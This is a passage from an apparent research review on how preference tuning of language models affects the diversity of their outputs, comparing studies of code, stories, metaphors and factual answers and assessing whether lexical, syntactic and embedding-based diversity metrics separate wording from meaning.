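The evidence for this step comes from only three RL models, all from Tulu 3. They were the only ones with an SFT counterpart, because Shypula and colleagues avoided pairing Tulu models with Meta's own tuned models. Comparing each model with its counterpart under three prompt styles gives nine pairs. The p-value was 0.004 on every measure, the lowest that nine pairs allow, so all nine must have moved in the same direction each time. But the pairs are not independent, since each model appears in three of them.

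The step also mixes two kinds of training. The Tulu 3 models had already gone through DPO, and their RL stage was RLVR, which trains on checkable tasks. That training could plausibly make a model better at writing programs that run, regardless of what preference tuning did earlier.

The step from SFT to DPO is a cleaner test of preference tuning, and its results are more modest. Both measures of form fell significantly, while effective semantic diversity rose slightly, by an amount that chance could explain. This fits the claim that usable content survives preference tuning, but doesn't show that it grows.

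SFT, by contrast, made programs much more likely to run but did not significantly change either measure of form, so quality can improve without a loss of variety in form. RLVR after DPO narrowed form further but left validity and effective semantic diversity roughly unchanged.

### Results among programs that work

These comparisons apply the quality test to meaning but not to form. Effective semantic diversity gives no credit to programs that fail, while lexical diversity includes their text. Syntactic diversity leaves out programs that Python cannot parse but includes those that crash when they run. Shypula and colleagues also calculated every measure on valid programs alone:

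| Comparison, valid programs only | Semantic diversity | Syntactic diversity | Lexical diversity | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT to DPO | −0.71 | −0.35 | −0.12 | −0.89* |
| SFT to RL | −3.12* | −0.28 | +0.08 | −2.25* |
| DPO to RL | −0.43 | −1.16* | −1.24* | −0.05 |

Applying the same filter throughout, leaving only working programs, reverses the pattern from SFT to RL. Meaning narrowed sharply, while form did not change significantly. The RL models' working programs duplicated one another's behaviour more often than the SFT models' did, but their text and structure were about as varied. Much of the SFT models' extra variety in form must therefore have come from programs that failed.

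The findings of Shypula and colleagues undermine the claim that only form narrowed. In the abstract of the 2025 workshop version, they wrote that preference tuning "reduces syntactic diversity while preserving semantic diversity", but they attributed the gain in effective semantic diversity to a larger number of good outputs, not to more variety among them. In the introduction to the full paper, they acknowledged that semantic diversity falls relative to SFT when only high-quality programs are counted. Preference tuning therefore preserved the supply of different working programs within a fixed number of attempts, but reduced the variety among the working programs themselves.

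A real narrowing of what the models attempt explains the fall in variety better than a side effect of the filter does. Suppose the tuned model attempted the same range of programs as the SFT model but made fewer mistakes. If the SFT model's mistakes had been spread evenly across ideas, variety among the valid programs would stay the same on average. If they had mostly affected unusual ideas, variety would rise as those ideas began to work. Variety would fall only if the SFT model had failed most often at its most common ideas, which seems unlikely. Nobody can confirm the narrowing directly, because a program that crashes leaves no complete set of results to compare.

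The evidence on form is weaker than the evidence on meaning. Nine or twelve comparisons can easily miss a moderate change, and the step from DPO to RL did reduce both measures of form among valid programs. For DPO alone, the fall in meaning narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). Karouzos and colleagues study the same problem in Olmo 3 by splitting the loss of variety according to whether the answers were correct.

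For someone who wants a few dozen different working programs, the tuned model is still the better choice, but that could change with more attempts. For example, an SFT model's outputs might be valid 30% of the time and spread evenly over 100 meanings, while a tuned model's outputs are valid 90% of the time but cover only 20 meanings. In 32 attempts, the SFT model would produce about 9 distinct valid outputs on average and the tuned model about 15. In 200 attempts, the SFT model would produce about 45, while the tuned model would have reached its limit of 20. Shypula and colleagues used 32 samples throughout and leave open whether some classes of model run out of new programs sooner than others.

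### Several answers gathered into one

A program has one meaning under this method, but an answer to a question can contain many ideas. If a tuned model includes in each answer the ideas that a base model would spread over several, its answers will be similar even though no information is lost. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that this explains much of the apparent loss of diversity.

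The title comes from an existing classification of the ways a model can represent different views. Under distributional pluralism, the variety appears across repeated answers, while under Overton pluralism, a single answer sets out the range of reasonable responses. (The Overton window is the range of opinions acceptable in public debate.) Suppose someone asks five times how to manage their time better. A base model might offer a different tip each time, and a tuned model might list all five tips every time. The tuned model's answers would not vary, but each would contain as much advice as the base model's five combined.

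Lake and colleagues compared the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its tuned version, Llama 2 Chat. They used 434 yes-or-no questions on disputed topics and 50 open-ended questions, mostly requests for advice or broad information, and sampled five answers to each question. To measure how similar two answers were, they reduced each to its set of word stems, leaving out common function words, and divided the number of stems the answers shared by the number that appeared in either.

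On the disputed questions, average similarity rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the tuned one, and the answers became about eleven times as long. On the open-ended questions, similarity rose from 0.11 to 0.34 and length nearly quadrupled. GPT-4 rated the tuned answers far more helpful. On the disputed questions, they scored 4.78 out of 5, compared with 2.21 for the base model's answers.

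Longer answers can score higher on this measure of similarity just because they are longer. If a topic has 100 relevant words, two answers that each use 20 of them at random will share about 4, for a similarity of 4/36, or 0.11. Two answers that each use 60 will share about 36, for a similarity of 36/84, or 0.43. So part of the rise in similarity may come only from the answers getting longer.

Length can't explain all of the similarity, though. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Lake and colleagues included for comparison, answered the disputed questions at about a quarter of Llama 2 Chat's length, yet its answers were even more alike, at 0.45. Such short answers have much less room to gather ideas together, so that explanation may not apply to every tuned model.

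To see whether useful content had disappeared, Lake and colleagues compared base and tuned models' answers to the open-ended questions. GPT-4 rated how fully the tuned answer covered the base answer's content and, separately, how helpful the base answer was. Where the tuned answer left a lot out, the base answer was usually poor. In one example, the base answer gave a block of computer-readable data instead of advice. They conclude that tuning removed little of value.

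The test would probably miss rare ideas. It sampled five base answers for each tuned answer at a temperature of 0.5, which favours a model's most likely words. A good suggestion that the base model makes once in fifty answers would seldom appear. GPT-4 also judged the helpfulness of whole answers, so a brief answer with one unusual, useful point might have scored badly.

The disputed questions give more direct evidence about meaning. GPT-4 sorted each answer into "yes", "no", "both" or "other", where "both" means that the answer presented the two sides. Most base model answers took one side. The tuned model shifted strongly towards "both" and was more consistent across its five answers to a question. Measured by stance, meaning did narrow between answers, although individual answers covered a wider range of views.

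Whether that counts as a loss depends on what someone wants from the model. A person who reads one answer sees more of the debate than before, but a person who asks for ten essays, each arguing its own case, may get ten balanced surveys. Short outputs also leave little room to gather ideas together. The suggestions in Padmakumar and He's essay experiment only continued a text in progress, and the finished essays had a smaller share of distinct points.

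Lake and colleagues then asked whether tuning had added anything that the base model could not produce. They prompted the base model in various ways and measured the word-stem overlap between each tuned answer and the closest of the base model's five answers. On the disputed questions, the overlap was 0.11 with a plain prompt, 0.27 when the prompt included three similar questions with the tuned model's answers, and 0.31 when it included a summary of the tuned answer they were trying to match. Two tuned answers to the same question overlapped at 0.36 on average.

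The summary contained much of the content, so the last figure mainly shows that the base model can write in the tuned model's style. But the examples alone brought it most of the way to that figure. These results suggest that tuning selects from what the base model can already do, consistent with the idea that it filters and combines existing content. Because Llama 2 Chat went through both SFT and preference tuning, the study can't show which stage caused the change.

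### Grammar in two generations of models

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence about form from a detailed analysis of grammar. The study compared six base models from 2023 or earlier, including four sizes of LLaMA, with six newer instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and three sizes of Qwen 2.5. Each model wrote opening paragraphs for *New York Times* articles from each article's headline and first three words.

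The English Resource Grammar, a computer grammar developed by linguists, then analysed each sentence. It identifies constructions, such as a noun with a modifier before it, and assigns each word a lexical type. A lexical type is a class of words that behave alike grammatically, such as transitive verbs that take a noun phrase as their object. "Lexical diversity" in this study means variety in these types, so swapping one ordinary transitive verb for another would not change it.

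One of the two measures is the Simpson index:

D = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of all constructions that belong to type i. D is the chance that two constructions drawn at random are of different types. With four equally common types it is 0.75. If one type makes up 70% of the total and the other three 10% each, it falls to 0.48. The other measure is Shannon entropy, which responds more to rare types.

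The newer models had less diversity in both constructions and lexical types, with the larger drop in lexical types. Human-written paragraphs from 2023 and 2025 scored almost the same, so a change in the news itself is an unlikely cause. The human writers varied their constructions more than any model did, but the older base models had the highest diversity of lexical types, above even the humans.

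The newer models also wrote fewer short sentences. Between 35% and 39% of the older models' sentences had fifteen tokens or fewer, close to the human figure of about a third, compared with 1% to 4% of the newer models' sentences. Sentence fragments fell from 10–13% to 2%, and the newer models used a much narrower range of punctuation.

Each model wrote one paragraph per headline, so this is a loss of diversity across inputs. Gude and colleagues found a uniform style across thousands of different stories, while Kirk and colleagues found only slight narrowing across inputs when they compared RLHF with SFT on summaries. The results need not conflict, because Gude's grammar study compared base models with fully tuned ones and used different measures from Kirk's.

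Besides their training, the models in the two groups also differ in size, developer, training data and prompts. The base models continued a text, while the newer models were told to act as a professional journalist and write one paragraph of several sentences, without a title. Those instructions alone could have removed many of the fragments and short sentences.

Gude and colleagues did not measure meaning, so their results can't show that content survived. Some details suggest it may not have. The newer models avoided specifics such as names, dates and measurements, and GPT-4o produced very few quotations. Leaving out who spoke, where and when removes information as well as the grammatical constructions that carried it. Gude and colleagues suspect that training against factual errors made the models more cautious.

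## The view that meaning narrows while wording stays varied

A tuned model asked for ten stories may word each one differently but give most of them much the same plot. In terms of the entropy split given earlier, this view holds that H(meaning) falls after tuning while H(wording given the meaning) holds steady or rises. If so, measures of wording make a tuned model look more varied than it is.

### Whole answers from base and tuned models

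Guo and colleagues found diverging trends in stories by six families of open models: Llama, Mistral, OLMo, Gemma, Qwen and Falcon. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of the model closest to seven billion parameters in each family. The models continued prompts from WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas and stories from a Reddit forum. Each model wrote one story per prompt, so the results concern diversity across different prompts.

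They measured lexical diversity by averaging distinct-n over single words, pairs and triples. They drew 40,000 n-grams at random from each model's output so that longer stories would not lower the score. They calculated syntactic diversity from parse trees and semantic diversity from embeddings, both by comparing single sentences rather than whole stories.

The instruction-tuned versions used a more varied vocabulary than the base versions, but their meaning narrowed, and their grammar narrowed even more. The view therefore holds for these stories only if "wording" means vocabulary and not grammar. A model can easily use a more varied vocabulary with less varied grammar, because sentences on different subjects can have the same parse tree.

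The tuned models' stories used a narrower range of sentence structures than human-written stories. About 99% of the models' structures fell within the human range, but the models covered only between 35% (Llama) and 75% (Qwen) of that range. Tuning made the models' vocabulary more varied, but it remained less varied than that of the human stories.

Distances between single sentences can't show whether two stories share a plot, because a model that told the same story about a haunted house and a haunted ship would produce sentences on different subjects. The comparison also includes the effect of SFT, and Guo and colleagues separated the training stages only for OLMo. They suggest that the choice of task explains why their results differ from those of Kirk and colleagues, who found that vocabulary narrowed too.

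Karouzos and colleagues measured per-input diversity instead. They studied thirteen checkpoints (saved versions) of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3. One is the base model. Three come from successive training stages of Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and three from the same stages of Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. The other six, called RL-Zero, were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

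The fifteen tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. Each checkpoint wrote sixteen outputs per prompt, for 500 prompts on most tasks. Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring anything, so the scores describe only the final answers. Averaging their results over the tasks gives:

| Average score | Base | Think, after all stages | Instruct, after all stages |
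|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Embedding distance | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Vendi Score | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| NLI diversity (tasks other than code) | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

EAD rose by more than a third, while embedding distance fell by about two thirds. The effective number of different answers among the sixteen fell by almost half.

The contrast was sharpest on story prompts. From the base model to Think, EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the Vendi Score from 6.9 to 2.6. On PRISM, a set of questions about contested values, EAD rose from 0.24 to 0.74 and embedding distance fell from 0.41 to 0.09. If tuned models combine several base answers into one, that could explain part of the change on PRISM, where a long answer can survey many opinions. It is a poor explanation for stories, because a story normally follows one plot.

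Karouzos and colleagues conclude that "the collapse is semantic, not lexical" and that tuned models use varied vocabulary and phrasing for identical content. The averages support the first claim better than the second, because the content of the stories still varied. A set of sixteen stories had a Vendi Score of 2.6, whereas identical stories would score 1. NLI diversity on the story prompts also stayed above 1, at 1.12 for Think, so the sentences still contradicted one another more often than they agreed. Five of the fifteen tasks are exceptions to the first claim, because wording narrowed along with meaning. On one set of news summaries, two sets of maths problems and two sets of coding problems, EAD fell for both tuned models.

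Some of the average rise in EAD may come from repetitive base-model output rather than from richer wording after tuning. In Think, most of the fall in embedding distance had happened by the end of SFT, so the averages do not measure the effect of preference tuning.

### Repeated plots in reworded stories

An embedding summarizes a whole answer, so it is hard to tell exactly what has become more alike. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, looked for repeated events instead. In one example, they gave GPT-4 the start of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which the narrator, hurrying to the station, asks a policeman the way. Kafka's policeman tells him to give up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations ended anything like this. The policeman told the narrator to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 used a bakery as a landmark.

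The wording of these directions varies, but each time a helpful policeman gives much the same directions. One says to go two blocks and turn left at the bakery, another to take the second left and cross the square, and a third to take the second left and pass the old library.

Xu and colleagues turned this observation into a measure, the Sui Generis score (Latin for "of its own kind"). They divide a story into short segments and cut it off after the first segment, then after the second, and so on. At each cut, a model writes K = 20 alternative continuations. GPT-4 then checks whether each continuation contains an event like the one in a later segment of the original, ignoring names and specific objects. For segment i and a cut after segment j, the echo rate is

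pᵢⱼ = continuations from cut j that contain the event in segment i / K

and the score of the segment is

SGᵢ = −Σ λʲ log pᵢⱼ / Σ λʲ, over all cuts j < i

With λ at 0.9, earlier cuts count for more, because an event that a model produces from only the opening is especially predictable. An event that appears in 2 of 20 continuations from the first cut and 10 of 20 from the second scores (0.9 × 2.30 + 0.81 × 0.69) / 1.71, or 1.54. An event that appears in every continuation scores 0.

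The test covered 50 stories from WritingPrompts, 50 plot summaries of television episodes, and stories that GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote from the same starting points. The human-written texts scored significantly higher than the models' stories. Xu and colleagues also scored some of Llama 3's stories against continuations by GPT-4. If the two models tended to produce different plots, the scores should have risen sharply. They rose by only 0.6 points for the television plots and 1.6 for the story prompts, while the gap between human and Llama 3 stories was more than 6 points. The two models, which come from different companies, therefore shared many plot elements.

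The average gap of more than 6 points must come largely from events that the models never repeated. The score uses a logarithm, which is undefined at zero, so an event with no echoes needs some minimum value. The highest score in a published example is 13.82, which matches a minimum of one in a million. An event that turns up in one continuation out of twenty at every cut scores 3.00. Going from no echoes to one in twenty therefore lowers the score by almost 11 points, while going from one in twenty to all twenty lowers it by only 3. The large gap fits the finding that human plots were rare among the models' continuations, but the score is less informative about how often the models repeated their own plots.

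Two checks suggest that the score reflects events rather than phrasing. When Llama 3 paraphrased ten human stories, their scores fell by only 4% on average. Four people also judged whether twenty pairs of plot segments contained similar events. Their answers had a rank correlation of 0.85 with GPT-4's, compared with 0.23 for n-gram diversity, 0.33 for Self-BLEU and 0.50 for embedding similarity. Twenty pairs are too few for precise estimates, but the ranking supports the claim that measures of wording miss repeated plots.

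The comparison with human writing has two weaknesses. Each starting point came with only one human text, and the score measures whether a model would repeat that text's events. If twenty people continued the same opening, they might also repeat one another. The continuations used for scoring were also generated with a setting that encourages repetition, because the model chose each word only from the most likely options that together made up half the probability.

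*Echoes in AI* covers only tuned models. It doesn't compare them with their base or SFT versions, so it can't show that preference tuning caused the repetition.

### The same idea from many models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, extended the question from plots to other kinds of ideas. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots, such as for a motto or a product description, and collected 50 responses to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity between two of the model's responses was above 0.8, equivalent to an embedding distance below 0.2. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

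Jiang and colleagues' main example is a request for a metaphor about time. They plotted 1,250 responses from 25 models in two dimensions and found a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They describe this as models converging on core ideas but phrasing them differently.

Other examples in the same study show repeated wording. Two models from different companies used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in product descriptions, and two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word. The results therefore include similar wording as well as similar meaning, and the similarity scores do not separate the two.

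Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, challenged the original study's similarity scores. The study compared them only with the similarity between responses to unrelated requests, which is around 0.1. Any two sensible responses to the same request will score higher because they share a topic and a format. A fairer comparison uses responses to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.72 when Schaeffer and colleagues identified them by clustering embeddings, and 0.70 when they had a language model label each response's main idea.

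Between 20% and 32% of these different-idea pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for different-idea pairs, so some convergence remains, though far less than the original comparison suggests.

Labels give a clearer picture of the time metaphors than similarity scores do. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label each response with what it compared time to. The labels cover 2,150 responses that the original team had shared, from 43 models, and 750 responses from 15 more recent models. A response with several metaphors could count more than once.

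| Time compared to | Original 43 models | 15 more recent models |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 90.2% | 80.5% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 4.5% | 16.4% |
| A weaver or weaving | 3.3% | 13.6% |

The two groups in the plot were misleading, since the responses contained one dominant idea and some rare ones. Nine in ten responses used the same comparison. This is stronger evidence of sameness in content than the plot was, partly because it doesn't depend on embeddings.

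But time was an extreme case. Across twelve topics, including love, food and the internet, the most common idea accounted for an average of 39% of the recent models' responses, or 48% of those the labelling model could classify. People may also favour the river, one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of them, so there is still no human baseline.

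Jiang and colleagues did not compare models before and after tuning. They leave open whether the sameness comes from pretraining data, alignment, memorization or contamination by other models' output. The labels don't show the cause either, because they also come from finished models.

### Comparisons closer to preference tuning

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, came closer to isolating preference tuning. They asked whether a model can stand in for a group of people who understand words differently. They compared five pairs of open models with seven billion parameters each. In each pair, one model had gone through preference tuning and the other mostly had not. To simulate different people, they raised the sampling temperature or put an invented personal background, unrelated text or scrambled text before each question.

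In one task, 150 simulated people each chose a colour twice for each of 199 words. The measure compares how much one person's two choices differ with how much different people's choices differ:

d = average over people of |ΔE(within a person) − ΔE(between people)| / √2

ΔE is the distance between two colours on a scale that approximates human perception. If the two colours that one person picks for "optimism" are 30 apart on average, and colours from two different people are also 30 apart, d is 0, because the group could consist of copies of one person whose choices vary. If each person's two choices are only 10 apart while different people's are still 30 apart, d is 20/√2, or 14.1. Colours vary equally between people in both groups, but only the second group's members differ consistently in what they associate with the word. For real people, d was 15.82.

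The second task used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A statistical model grouped the answers and estimated the probability that the population held more than one concept of each animal or politician. Among real people, it was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians.

None of the models matched people on colours, and only a few models, all without preference tuning, matched them on similarity. Preference tuning was associated with a further drop of about 0.5 points on colours and 0.08 in the probability of several concepts. Both drops were statistically significant, but the colour drop is small compared with the human score of 15.82. The Gemma pair was an exception in some of the temperature tests.

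These results concern a kind of meaning that average distance can miss. Two simulated people agreed about as often as two real people, or less often, so their answers did vary, but the simulated people did not fall into groups with different concepts. Murthy and colleagues take this as a sign that added randomness does not reproduce real differences of understanding.

The study is only loosely a before-and-after comparison. Its sole base model, from the Llama family, gave too many invalid answers to use, so all the remaining pairs compare tuned models with other tuned models. The results therefore don't include the gap between a base model and a finished one. But OpenChat, which served as the model without preference tuning in one pair, had already gone through some reinforcement learning. In two other pairs, the models shared a base but had gone through different fine-tuning, so preference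 tuning was not the only difference. The study did not test wording, since each answer was a colour code or a name.

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) had a tuned model answer 790 factual questions ten times each. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. For 40% of them, all ten answers fell into what Liu calls a single semantic cluster. Some error-detection methods treat disagreement between repeated answers as a warning, so they would miss a wrong answer that the model gives all ten times.

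However, the 40% figure is based on shared pairs of neighbouring characters, not on meaning. Two answers join the same cluster if at least 0.4 of the pairs that occur in either answer occur in both. "The earth is flat" and "the earth is not flat" have an overlap of 0.79, so they join the same cluster. Two answers that express the same meaning in different words could land in separate clusters. A high count is therefore evidence of repeated wording, whereas this view predicts varied wording.

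A second count, based on embeddings, fits the view better. It put all ten answers in one cluster for 79% of the questions. So on at least 39% of the questions, the answers had similar embeddings but were spelled too differently to form one cluster. This is the pattern of varied wording around a repeated answer, although the size of the group depends on the thresholds. At the same embedding threshold, one embedding model gave 78% and another 92%. The character-based figures also show an unexplained rise. Liu reports that the share of questions with a single cluster goes from 28% to 55% as the threshold goes from 0.3 to 0.5, but a stricter similarity threshold should merge fewer answers. The numbers would make sense if the threshold applied to difference instead.

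Sameness is also less of a loss here than in stories, since a factual question often has one correct answer.

Liu used 200 of the questions to compare models before and after tuning. The base version of Qwen3-14B gave a single cluster on 1.0% of them, and the instruction-tuned version did so on 28.5%. For Zephyr, which has separate versions from each stage, the share was zero for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO, so DPO added five questions. For Tulu 3, the share was zero until the last version, which had gone through both DPO and RLVR and gave a single cluster on one question. All of these comparisons used character overlap, so they show that answers became more alike in wording but don't measure any change in meaning.

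## Whether the metrics separate wording from meaning

Some of the disagreement about preference tuning could come from the metrics rather than the models. Embedding distance might fall only because answers share more words, and a count of distinct n-grams might rise because the answers cover more ideas. Tevet and Berant tested metrics for this problem on sets of answers whose variety they controlled. Later studies ran similar tests with other encoders (the models that produce embeddings) and with language models as judges.

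### Two tests with known answers

In both tests, Tevet and Berant change one setting that controls how varied a set of answers should be, and they score each metric by its rank correlation with that setting. The tasks are writing the last sentence of a short story, replying to a Reddit comment, and continuing a line from a film after its first three words.

The first test varies the sampling temperature. At higher temperatures, a model picks unlikely words more often. Models wrote sets of ten answers at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. For a story about a man who sees a fire next door and calls the authorities, most of the endings at 0.25 were "It was a fire." At 1.1, they included "It turned out to be a mechanic" and "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was."

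The second test used answers written by people and controlled how much their content varied. Each worker wrote five answers that differed as much as possible, then chose one and rephrased it five times without changing its meaning. For each task, this gave 100 sets with varied content and 100 with constant content, and the wording varied in all of them. Other people then rated how diverse each set was.

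| Rank correlation | Stories | Replies | Three-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With temperature** | | | |
| Distinct n-grams | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Sentence-BERT distance | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Human ratings | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| **With variety of content** | | | |
| Distinct n-grams | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sentence-BERT distance | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

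The content results are better than they look. The content setting has only two values, so even a metric that separated the two kinds of set perfectly would reach only about 0.87, unless many of its scores were tied.

Tevet and Berant found that distinct n-grams tracked temperature best and content worst, and concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of an answer. Similarly, Guo and colleagues later found that higher temperatures raised the lexical diversity of stories by six models but had no consistent effect on their semantic diversity.

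However, whether n-gram measures lead in the temperature test depends on the type of correlation. Rank correlation measures only how well a metric orders the sets, while Pearson correlation also depends on how closely the relationship follows a straight line. On replies, a measure of n-gram overlap had a Pearson correlation of 0.60 with temperature, compared with 0.77 for human ratings.

Human ratings are an imperfect standard too. In a pilot, people gave low diversity ratings to varied sets of poor answers, so raters in the main study judged quality first and were told to ignore it when rating diversity. Raters asked about form alone also tended to give higher ratings to the sets with varied content, with correlations of 0.35, 0.56 and 0.40 on the three tasks. Either those sets really were more varied in form, or the raters' impression of content affected their ratings of form.

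### How much embeddings depend on wording

Distinct n-grams still correlated somewhat with content, because sets with varied content also tended to have more varied wording. That difference in wording may explain part of Sentence-BERT's success. To check, Tevet and Berant collected 6,000 sets and selected half of them so that variety in wording did not predict variety in content. They sorted the sets by distinct n-gram score, divided them into groups of 40 with similar scores, and took equal numbers of sets with and without varied content from each group.

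Khoriaty and colleagues later tried their surprise score on this subset. Sentence-BERT's correlations with content were only 0.07 to 0.15 lower there than on all 6,000 sets. Embedding distance therefore partly reflects wording, but it keeps most of its ability to detect content when differences in wording are removed. People did better on a sample from the subset, with correlations of 0.78, 0.70 and 0.84, compared with 0.68, 0.60 and 0.75 for Sentence-BERT.

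Neither test includes sets with uniform wording and varied content, such as reviews that follow one template but reach opposite verdicts. Those sets would be the most relevant to the claim that form narrows while content stays varied. If embedding distance doesn't capture that variety, a model that has narrowed only in form could appear to have narrowed in meaning too.

### A later test with a model as judge

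*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) compares twelve metrics on a task in which a model must write sensible sentences containing given words. In one set of four sentences using "walk", "dog", "take", "park" and "couple", the couple sometimes leaves the dog behind. A second set mostly rearranges the statement that they walk the dog every morning or evening. Self-BLEU, reversed so that higher means more diverse, was higher for the second set, at 0.59 to 0.49. The Vendi Score, a diversity measure calculated from embeddings, was higher for the first, at 2.7 to 1.9.

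For a larger comparison, GPT-4o rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues then counted how often each metric agreed with GPT-4o about which of two sets was more diverse. Guessing would give 50% agreement. They made some sets deliberately bad, by asking for grammatical nonsense or by shuffling words, and compared bad sets only with other bad sets. The table gives the results for sentences by GPT-4 Turbo. It uses a version of the Vendi Score that gives more weight to rare items.

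| Agreement with GPT-4o | All pairs | Sensible sentences | Nonsense or shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU, up to three words | 48.4% | 73.5% | 27.6% |
| Distinct four-word sequences | 64.0% | 61.7% | 65.9% |
| Average embedding distance | 76.9% | 72.3% | 80.7% |
| Vendi Score from embeddings | 80.7% | 80.2% | 81.1% |

Zhang and colleagues recommend measures of content over measures of form, but much of the advantage of content measures comes from the bad sentences. On sensible sentences, Self-BLEU did as well as average embedding distance, and only the Vendi Score was clearly ahead of both. The results on bad sentences also depend on how diversity was defined, because GPT-4o was instructed not to treat nonsense as genuine variety. Five people with linguistic training checked GPT-4o's judgements, but only on sensible sentences. They agreed with it 80.6% of the time on average,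 and only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The advantage of content measures also varied by task. Self-BLEU and the Vendi Score both reached about 77% when models explained why a statement made no sense. When models described relationships between two concepts, Self-BLEU reached 60% and the Vendi Score 67%.

Shuffling all the words in each sentence into nonsense raised reversed Self-BLEU, which measures variety in wording, from 80 to 97 out of 100. It barely changed average embedding distance, which is meant to measure variety in meaning (27 before, 28 after). Grammatical nonsense, however, raised embedding distance to 42. Base models produce more incoherent text than tuned ones, so embedding distance may fall after tuning partly because the model writes less nonsense, rather than because it expresses fewer ideas.

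### Newer encoders and judges

That study used SimCSE, an encoder from 2021, and Tevet and Berant used an even older version of Sentence-BERT. Studies of preference tuning often use different encoders. Karouzos and colleagues, for example, used all-mpnet-base-v2, a later Sentence-BERT model, so the earlier test results may not apply exactly to their scores.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) used jina-embeddings-v3, a 2024 encoder, because it ranked highest on a benchmark of how well models judge whether two sentences have similar meanings. A model that does well on that task may not measure the diversity of a set well. For example, in Tevet and Berant's content test, a BERT model trained on human similarity ratings had a correlation of 0.46 on replies, lower than both Sentence-BERT and people.

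Some evidence from longer texts counts against embeddings. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people rated sets of five stories generated with three methods from 30 prompts. Their ranking of the methods was closer to the study's own diversity reward than to embedding distance. But ranking three methods is a small test, and the raters may have given some varied sets low scores because the writing was poor, as raters did in Tevet and Berant's pilot.

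Model judges also have problems. When Zhang and colleagues first asked GPT-4o to pick the more diverse of two sets, it chose the second one 87% of the time, so they switched to ratings. Shypula and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate the similarity of programs. The resulting diversity score mostly rose with temperature, much as lexical diversity did, so a judge's score can also depend on wording.

A metric's name doesn't reliably indicate what it measures. *Mind the Gap* calculates one Vendi Score from n-gram counts, which measures wording, and another from embeddings, which measures meaning. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) defines NLI diversity as the average probability that one output entails another, so a lower score means more diversity. Under the definition that Karouzos and colleagues use, a higher score means more diversity.

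### What varied wording can show about meaning

As Tevet and Berant observed, meaning can hardly vary while the wording stays the same. If each text has one definite meaning, a set of answers can't have more meanings than wordings, but it can have fewer. For example, sixteen differently worded answers could have anywhere from one to sixteen meanings.

A very low lexical diversity score, like that of the largest OPT model's near-identical summaries, is strong evidence that meaning has narrowed too. Higher scores are ambiguous. However, n-gram measures count shared word sequences, so answers that follow a long template and differ in one decisive word will score low even if they have opposite meanings.

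A model can also lose many wordings without losing any meanings. The SFT model in the earlier entropy example has four wordings for each of four meanings. If it kept only one wording per meaning, it would have four different answers instead of sixteen but still express all four meanings.

Guo and colleagues calculated how closely the types of diversity were correlated in their benchmark, which covered six models and five tasks:

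| Pair of measures | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| Lexical and semantic | −0.14 |
| Lexical and syntactic | 0.13 |
| Syntactic and semantic | 0.55 |

Vocabulary scores had almost no linear relationship with grammar or meaning scores, while grammar and meaning scores tended to rise together. Vocabulary scores are therefore weak predictors of grammar scores, and the two don't fit well under a single measure of "form". The correlations also don't support treating vocabulary and meaning scores as measures of the same thing.

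Low correlations across pooled tasks don't prove that vocabulary and meaning are independent, because differences between tasks can hide a relationship within each task. For example, human-written summaries in the benchmark had limited vocabulary and grammar but the most varied meaning of any task, because they covered many news topics in a similar style. Two measures could rise together among models on every task and still show no correlation when the tasks are pooled.

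Correlations across models also can't show whether the metrics respond to tuning in the same way. Agreement between metrics can depend on the quality of the text. Zhang and colleagues found that most metrics agreed reasonably well about sensible sentences, but metrics of form and content often disagreed about bad ones.

### When two measures of meaning disagree

Measures of meaning sometimes contradict each other. In code, Shypula and colleagues got opposite results when they ran the programs and when they compared the programs' embeddings. The table gives effect sizes and groups DPO and RL models together as preference-tuned.

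| Comparison | Diversity by running programs | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| Base to preference-tuned, all programs | +1.29 | −2.29 |
| SFT to preference-tuned, all programs | +0.77 | −1.86 |
| SFT to preference-tuned, valid programs only | −1.31 | −1.39 |

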